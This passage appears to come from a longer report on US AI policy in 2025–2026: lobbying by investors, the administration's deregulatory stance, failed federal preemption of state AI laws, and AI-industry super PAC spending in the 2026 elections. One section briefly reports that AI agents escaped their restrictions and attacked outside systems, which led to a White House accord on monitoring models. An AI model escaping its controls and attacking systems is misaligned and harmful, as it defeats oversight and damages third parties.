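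The companies' positions changed along with the text. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, instead asked Newsom to accept compliance with European or federal rules as sufficient, and welcomed the law once he had signed it. Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs acknowledged that legislators had considered start-ups, but he still objected to regulating how developers build AI instead of how people use it, and predicted that the law would entrench the largest companies. Because of the law's $500 million revenue test, only the largest companies faced substantial new costs.

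Illinois also took up AI safety in SB 315, and California adopted further AI laws in September 2026. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies could not expect to win in every state, and they had already begun asking the federal government to override state laws.

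## How did opponents of AI regulation gain influence in the White House?

The investors who wanted Washington to override state laws had allies there because several of them had backed Donald Trump in 2024. Some of their colleagues then joined his government, and the investors quickly got much of what they wanted from the president. They got far less from Congress, where Republicans helped defeat them.

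### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz claimed in July 2024 that start-ups had stayed out of politics for the two men's entire careers. They accused federal agencies of preparing to treat AI as harshly as they had treated cryptocurrency. Eleven days later they endorsed Trump in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Andreessen had supported Hillary Clinton against Trump in 2016. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Horowitz's claim that the future of their business, of technology and of America was "literally at stake".

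They gave three main reasons. Andreessen put most weight on President Biden's proposal to tax people worth more than $100 million at 25%, including on their unrealised gains. He called it "the final straw for me". A founder whose shares rose by $100 million on paper might owe as much as $25 million in cash, and Andreessen predicted that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay. But the proposal let people whose wealth was mostly in hard-to-sell assets postpone the tax on those assets for an extra charge, so many founders could have avoided these sales.

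Their second reason was Biden's executive order on AI, which Andreessen said would create "an OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries. The phrase fits Sam Altman's proposal for licences better than the order, which required reports but not permission. Andreessen also said White House officials had told him that the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to mathematics used in AI. This is his own account, and Biden's order contained no such measure. Horowitz said he was probably most concerned by the precautionary thinking he saw in Europe.

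The third reason was cryptocurrency, an industry in which their firm had invested heavily. They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, of trying to crush it. Hetzner objects that they did not mention Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, which had helped prompt the scrutiny.

Taxes and cryptocurrency therefore mattered at least as much as AI. The day after the podcast, the investor David Sacks posted a list of 17 Trump supporters (Fortune, 2024). It included Elon Musk, who had signed the call for a pause and endorsed California's safety bill a month after Sacks's post. In Tech Policy Press' *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot with Donald Trump*, the political scientist Henry Farrell considered much of the "Little Tech" campaign straightforward lobbying, but thought Andreessen and Horowitz sincerely saw entrepreneurs as heroes.

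Silicon Valley was divided. Within weeks, more than 100 venture capitalists, including Vinod Khosla, had pledged to vote for Kamala Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. In October, Horowitz told his staff that he would also donate to support Harris, whom he had known for years.

### Who took office

In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks as his adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks became the administration's main voice against safety rules. In October 2025 he repeated Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

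Sriram Krishnan left a partnership at Andreessen Horowitz to become senior policy adviser on AI. Within days of his appointment, Trump's nationalist supporters attacked him because he had supported letting more skilled foreigners settle in the United States. Andreessen and Horowitz had asked for more skilled immigration in their agenda, but in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers.

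Michael Kratsios had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and been chief technology officer in Trump's first government. He returned as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *More than 60 Organizations Sign White House Pledge to Support AI Education* (Kelly, 2025) quotes him as director on keeping America technologically dominant. Scott Kupor, previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, took charge of the federal workforce.

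Sacks left his post in 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He told the laboratory heads to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. The story presents him as a supporter of their warnings and of a slowdown, but the remark only puts the responsibility for slowing down on the companies rather than the government.

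### The first seven months

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Biden's Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring reports on large models but never finished it, so the requirement ended without a fight in Congress or the courts. Three days later Trump signed his own order, which made American "dominance" in AI the goal of federal policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

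Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, presented the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He told the delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also repeated Andreessen's argument, advising governments to ask who benefits when a large, established company requests safety rules. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported.

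*America's AI Action Plan* followed on 23 July 2025. Chiang quotes its opening words, in which Trump called it "a national security imperative" for the United States to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The plan has three parts, on faster innovation, on data centres and electricity, and on international diplomacy and security. It encourages open-weight models, as the signatories of the 2023 letters had wanted. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money.

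However, officials accepted some concerns about dangerous AI. In the same plan they supported research into how models work and how to control them, tests for national security risks, and safeguards on orders of synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to make a disease. They had also kept Biden's AI testing institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration accepted testing as long as companies volunteered for it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center examine early versions of their models before release, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports.

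### How the ban on state laws was built, and who broke it

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, but overriding state laws usually takes an act of Congress. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. They chose that bill because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, while ordinary bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The House passed it on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

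The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about money out of budget bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants for broadband internet.

| Version | Length | What happened to a state that kept regulating AI | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | 10 years | It could not enforce most of its AI laws | Rewritten to satisfy the Byrd Rule |
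| Cruz, June 2025 | 10 years | It risked losing its share of $500 million in new broadband money | Accepted by the Senate's parliamentarian |
| Cruz and Blackburn, 29 June 2025 | 5 years | The same penalty, with exemptions for some laws, such as those protecting children | Abandoned within about a day |

Cruz's workaround satisfied the rule but drew new opposition. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), groups warned that states could lose money from the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not only the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the commerce committee's senior Democrat, made the same claim. Cruz's side disputed it, but rural states counting on the grants had reason to worry.

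On 27 June, 17 of the country's 27 Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the ban. They praised the rest of Trump's bill and accepted that America was competing with China over AI. But they objected that the ban would block laws their states had already passed, such as Arkansas's prohibition on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement to disclose when someone is talking to an AI. They also complained that Congress was "burying" the ban in a larger bill without public debate. Forty state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators also opposed the ban.

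Trump's nationalist supporters attacked the ban in harsher terms. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* recounts how the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and called it an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Andreessen had spent two years presenting deregulation as a defence against such monopolists. Davis also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, while Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed for the ban. Trump said nothing specific about it in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

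Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had the most influence at the end. Her state had passed a law against copying musicians' voices with AI, and she had campaigned for years for online protections for children. She agreed to Cruz's shorter version on 29 June. Child-safety groups then pointed out that it exempted only laws that did not place a "disproportionate burden" on AI, and that companies could argue any law with real effect did so. Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, worked with Encode AI, one of the groups behind California's SB 1047, and many others to organise a letter against the compromise.

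Blackburn abandoned the deal within 24 hours. In a speech quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she listed the technology bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead. Early on 1 July she and Cantwell moved to strip the ban from the bill. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban.

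The vote count exaggerates the opposition, because senators had nothing to gain by defending the ban once the deal had collapsed. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and he said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". But Republicans held a majority of 53 to 47, and the ban's supporters could not keep their losses to the three Republican votes they could spare.

Sacks and Krishnan could advise a president who was free to sign orders, but the ban failed in the Senate, whose members answered to governors, parents and musicians at home. Hardly any of the ban's Republican opponents mentioned extinction. The counter-movement had spent two years arguing that AI would not kill everyone, but that argument did not address the concerns of a governor who wanted to punish people for making fake nude pictures of children. The ban's supporters had tied the debate over extinction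 to these other harms by trying to stop nearly all state AI laws instead of only those on frontier models.

### An order in place of a law

The administration tried again to ban state AI rules in November 2025, this time through the yearly defence bill, which Congress always passes. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida were among the Republican governors who objected (Justin, *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*). Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, sent congressional leaders a letter from House members opposing the ban, and Congress left it out of the bill.

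On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money left over from the broadband programme, restoring without a vote the link between AI laws and broadband that the Senate had just removed. Having learned from that defeat, he also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would leave states' child-safety rules alone.

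Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said in response that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right that an executive order directs federal officials and does not bind a state legislature. Preemption normally rests on an act of Congress, so the task force had to persuade judges that a state law conflicted with a federal statute or the Constitution.

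Lawsuits can lead states to weaken their AI laws. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new law removed important testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Polis had doubted the original law from the start and legislators had already postponed it. The original law addressed present harms, so it did not bear on the dispute over existential risk.

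In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, asked for comments on its own theory that laws like Colorado's were invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to override state law either.

### The case for a single national rule, and the answers to it

The administration argues that AI will bring economic growth and military strength, and that China will gain both if America slows down. On this view, 50 sets of state rules would hold back companies that compete with a single Chinese state. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump has also said that federal law enforcement can deal with criminals who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

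The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

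Matt Schruers, who heads the group, has a better argument. He points out that some online safety laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict collecting the personal information they would use to do so. Such conflicts are real and cost small companies more than large ones. But they are much less of a problem for frontier models, because New York's legislators rewrote their law to resemble California's, and the main duties in both apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

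The Republican governors had answered the argument about China by writing that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to win. Critics can also point out that in December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Sacks had defended chip exports by arguing that they would keep other countries dependent on American technology. That may be true, but a shortage of advanced chips was one of China's main handicaps in AI. A government that cared most about staying ahead would have had more obvious reason to worry about the chip sales than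 about a requirement to publish a safety plan.

### Bills in Congress during 2026

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the bill did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

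They introduced it in the House in July as the FRONTIER Act. It was much narrower than the 2025 ban, covering only developers that had trained models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047 and Biden's order. States could not impose new duties on these developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill would have left alone most of the laws the Republican governors had defended, while stopping new state rules of the kind that safety advocates had won in California.

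Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes such a pause because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His own proposal would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. By mid-September, Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

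### The accord and the new czar

That summer's accidents, in which AI agents escaped their restrictions and attacked outside systems, made it harder for the White House to do nothing. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. He uses it for AI in general, not for Bostrom's idea of a machine far cleverer than people.

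Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Engineers will monitor models during training and use, partly to make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor will check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports.

On paper the accord goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audits. But the signatories did not agree on a common testing method, and nobody can fine a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories left open the possibility of later making its terms law, which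 matters most to safety advocates.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a corporate lawyer with no background in technology who chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (KUNR and Carter, 2026) lists Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Kupor, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner, among the other members. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still advise the president.

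When an intelligence chief replaced an investor, the emphasis shifted from business to national security, but the policy stayed the same. Clayton rejected a pause in September, arguing that other countries would carry on. He later said that "the risk of not being first is high", because adversaries with better AI would add to every other danger. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), he has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

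### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may pass AI laws. Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act within weeks. Her new version would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, an approach known as floor preemption. She also wants companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build more capable AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him.

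Schruers's group wants one standard for the whole country. A federal minimum would not provide that, because California could still demand more. Butler favours a federal law that matches the strongest state protections, so that states would have less reason to add their own.

Trump can veto any of this until January 2029. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

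## What did AI industry money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

In August 2025, soon after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, investors who wanted such a ban began raising money to influence congressional elections through a new super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. A Washington Post report from that month, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, put the group's starting funds at more than $100 million and said its goal was "to quash a philosophical debate" over whether AI might overpower humanity. The group describes its aims more narrowly. It wants one national framework to replace state laws, and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes it as opposing rules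 that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

### Copying the cryptocurrency industry

Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few critics to deter others. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. They spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which decides who reaches the general election, and $40 million helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the banking committee. Andreessen and Horowitz were among Fairshake's biggest donors. Josh Vlasto, who works on Fairshake's communications, became one of Leading the Future's two chief strategists, alongside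 the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt.

Leading the Future spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. A nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave the super PAC $50 million in all, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million with his wife Anna. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Ron Conway, an investor who mostly supports Democrats, gave far less. HR NEWS (2026) reports that the main committee raised $50.3 million in 2025. About $50 million of that came from the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz, so the group depended almost entirely on four people, two of them partners in a firm that owns a stake in OpenAI.

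### Why the advertisements seldom mentioned AI

In Texas, American Mission supported Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, in a crowded Republican primary. Its advertisements called him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs, and he won the nomination. In New York, Think Big's attacks were about immigration. The strategists chose subjects that each party's voters already cared about, as Fairshake had done for the cryptocurrency industry.

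The industry's donors had good reason to leave AI out of their advertisements. The Los Angeles Times cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. An advertisement promising lighter rules would have reminded these voters of something they disliked. The candidate still knows who paid for the help, and may remember it when a bill comes up. But because the advertisements did not raise the issue, a victory for Gober does not show whether Texans want less regulation of AI.

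The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, also accused Think Big and American Mission of concealing who finally received their money. It complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign spending records, that the committees had sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

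### Meta and Public First

Meta kept its money separate and aimed it at state politics, where most American AI laws originate. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta could expect more direct control over this money than over a gift to a shared fund. Focusing on the states also made sense because Congress had failed to override their AI laws, so a company that wanted to change those laws had to influence state lawmakers.

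The opposing network, Public First, began a few months after Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to support candidates who wanted stricter oversight. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Public First has the same structure as Leading the Future, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The network wants frontier developers to be more open about their models, supports limits on chip exports, and opposes overriding state laws.

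Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and more later. By the summer the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because a nonprofit that can pay for public education with one donor's money has more of its other donors' money left for politics. In May, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* reported that Public First had not disclosed who was paying for its super PACs' campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million personally.

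Carson's side therefore had commercial interests behind it too. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and staff, and WYSU (2026) reports that both were planning to sell shares to the public. Andreessen's label "bootlegger" could apply to donors on either side, so donors' motives don't show which network was right.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. He was running for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, in a district so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress.

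Think Big's campaign against Bores hardly discussed the RAISE Act and instead attacked him over his past work for Palantir, which supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out President Trump's deportations. Mailings and text messages urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and that Lonsdale, who helped found Palantir and supports Trump's border policy, was paying for the attack. Early in the campaign, Bores told Bloomberg that the group's openness about its motive had been "nothing but a benefit so far".

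By June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). A narrower count in FEC records gives about $13.2 million for Public First. Another super PAC, with support from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million on Micah Lasher, Bores's colleague in the assembly. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, the most in any House primary of the 2026 elections.

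Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, 11%. Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul had all endorsed Lasher.

Leading the Future set out to keep Bores, the author of a law it disliked, out of Congress, and he lost. It is less clear that its money caused his defeat. Lasher might have won on his endorsements alone, and some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by making him famous as the AI industry's enemy. Lasher won by 4.1 percentage points, so the attacks decided the race if they moved about 21 in every 1,000 voters from Bores to him, but published vote counts cannot show whether they did.

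The policy gain was even smaller, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the technology writer Molly White, who said before the result that one junior member would have little influence over AI law anyway. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

### Brockman's second $25 million

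The super PAC had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they never gave the second half. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction" for them (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The public learned of this only on 30 September, from the New York Times.

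Employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity, and in May he said he did not agree with all the group's spending decisions. OpenAI then published a blog post saying that no outside political group spoke for it, and Brockman wrote to the staff ten days later.

Brockman probably withdrew before New York voted in the Bores race, although NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, says he did so amid an outcry from employees after it. An OpenAI executive showed staff a preview of the blog post on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). If the company published it within a week or so, Brockman's message came before the vote. In that case, OpenAI's employees were objecting to the campaign itself, whether or not it worked.

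In July a group of them pledged more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC formed to oppose Leading the Future. Conway distanced himself from Leading the Future in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future could afford to lose Brockman's money, since it still had tens of millions of dollars. But employees had made one of its four main donors stop giving, which voters and legislators had not done.

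### The results in November

According to Bloomberg's report on the 3 November elections, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won. Two of the 48 races were still uncalled, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's candidates won 89% of their decided races, and Public First's won 59%.

The pattern was different in the close races. The vote shares below are from Sataua's article the next morning, so the final figures may differ slightly.

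| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from American Mission and a linked committee | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from American Mission | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from American Mission | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
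| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Think Big; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |

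Graham's defeat was the most expensive. Trump had picked her to run in South Carolina, which he had won by 18 points in 2024. When her lead shrank, a new super PAC called Building the Future, which supports data centres and is closely linked to Leading the Future, joined American Mission in paying for her campaign. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Andrews will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than two decades.

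The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a slogan, but a national swing against Republicans also helps explain her loss. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran. All three losing Republicans on Leading the Future's side of the table faced that swing. It also helped Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's AI law. Singer faced it too and lost despite Public First's money.

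Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. He could point to Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, who both won House seats with Public First's help. But they would probably have supported AI regulation in Congress regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

### Why the groups avoided contested races

Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although its network had $34 million in hand. Public First had spent $1.1 million. Sledge calculated that the two networks had put 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, after spending $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future finished the campaign with a little over $20 million unspent.

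Sledge attributes the retreat to the public's growing dislike of AI, and quotes Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen, who said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives another reason, citing TechCrunch. Leading the Future considered money more effective in primaries, where it could make a little-known candidate familiar and influence the candidate's views on AI.

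Both explanations are plausible. A group that had always planned to concentrate on primaries would have had less need for the $34 million it still held in October. But primaries usually decide who holds a safe seat, so spending on them was reasonable even before the backlash. Public First also spent more than $1.6 million on a North Carolina primary in March, helping Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly win renomination.

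### How much did they spend?

Published totals for the same groups differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they cover different things. In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). FEC records show that the main committee raised about $75 million, with $50.3 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The larger figure probably included pledges, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million.

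Bloomberg estimated that the group spent at least $54 million, which fits these records, since $75 million less the $20 million left over is $55 million. Roughly $37 million of this paid for advertising about congressional candidates. TechCrunch counted $27.4 million on primaries, and WIRED about $10 million on the general election. The rest must have covered staff, other costs, and more than $2 million of advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida.

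Public First's self-reported figure of more than $63 million is harder to reconcile. If Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of the $50.7 million that Sledge found in the primaries, Public First spent about $23 million there and little more in the general election. Its total may include its nonprofit's issue advertising, or transfers such as the $3 million it gave to a committee supporting Wiener.

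Adding up committees' spending can also count the same money twice. Between April and June, Leading the Future passed $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports, and those committees then spent it on candidates. White's database, Tech Influence Watch, includes only spending for or against candidates, which totals $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That is the best figure for comparing the industry's election spending with other groups'. The two networks' headline totals add up to $117 million, so they must include a good deal of money that was not spent for or against candidates.

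### What a win rate can and cannot show

A committee that supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect 42 winners out of 48 (38.8 + 3.2), even if its money changes no votes. These chances are invented, but Leading the Future could still reach 42 winners when Bloomberg counted 41, with two races undecided.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes super PACs' deliberate habit of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners, partly to buy loyalty and partly to improve their win rates. In 2024, an advocacy group linked to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90% chance of winning. The habit also casts doubt on the record that made Fairshake famous, 52 winners in the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. In 2026, the side supported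 by combined cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be called.

A win rate also counts a $50,000 gift and an $8 million campaign equally. White's *Election results* tracks primary spending by both industries in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars went to the winning side, because the groups spent many of their largest sums on races that were hard to win.

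To measure the money's effect, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. One way is to take the gap between a candidate's result and a forecast made before the advertising began, and compare it with the gap for similar candidates who got no help. This would separate the difficulties particular to Graham from those all Republicans faced in 2026. A better method would be an experiment, in which a committee could choose at random which towns receive its mailings and then compare the votes.

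Experiments of this kind give little reason to expect large effects in November. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, calls and mail, and found that campaigning in American general elections had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. Persuasion seems easier in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. So Leading the Future probably had more influence in the spring than in the autumn, but its results don't show how much.

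### Were legislators deterred?

An industry can gain influence without winning many races if other politicians learn to avoid offending it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said early in 2026 that members of both parties were "scared" of another Fairshake. His remark is evidence from an opponent that the threat was working, at least before any votes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who thought Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers out of supporting any AI safety rules.

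By November the threat looked weaker. Bores had lost, but his opposition to the industry had attracted nearly twice as much in support as the $8 million spent attacking him. Sherrod Brown, the most prominent candidate Fairshake helped defeat in 2024, won a Senate seat in Ohio even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against him. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's spending.

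The candidates Leading the Future backed did not reliably side with its donors either. It had spent $2 million on Donalds, but he came out in favour of state AI laws that the donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

Deterrence is difficult to detect, though, because its effects are bills that nobody introduces or clauses that somebody quietly removes. A fair test would compare how many AI bills members sponsor before and after June 2026, and check whether those most exposed to a primary challenge became more cautious than the rest. That evidence will be available only from 2027, when the new Congress sits. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028, so members also have to consider the next campaign.

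Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the results by saying that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will be four short, and 41 senators are enough to block a bill. But the national law that the donors want normally needs 60 votes too.

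## How did the counter-movement answer the calls for a slowdown in 2026?

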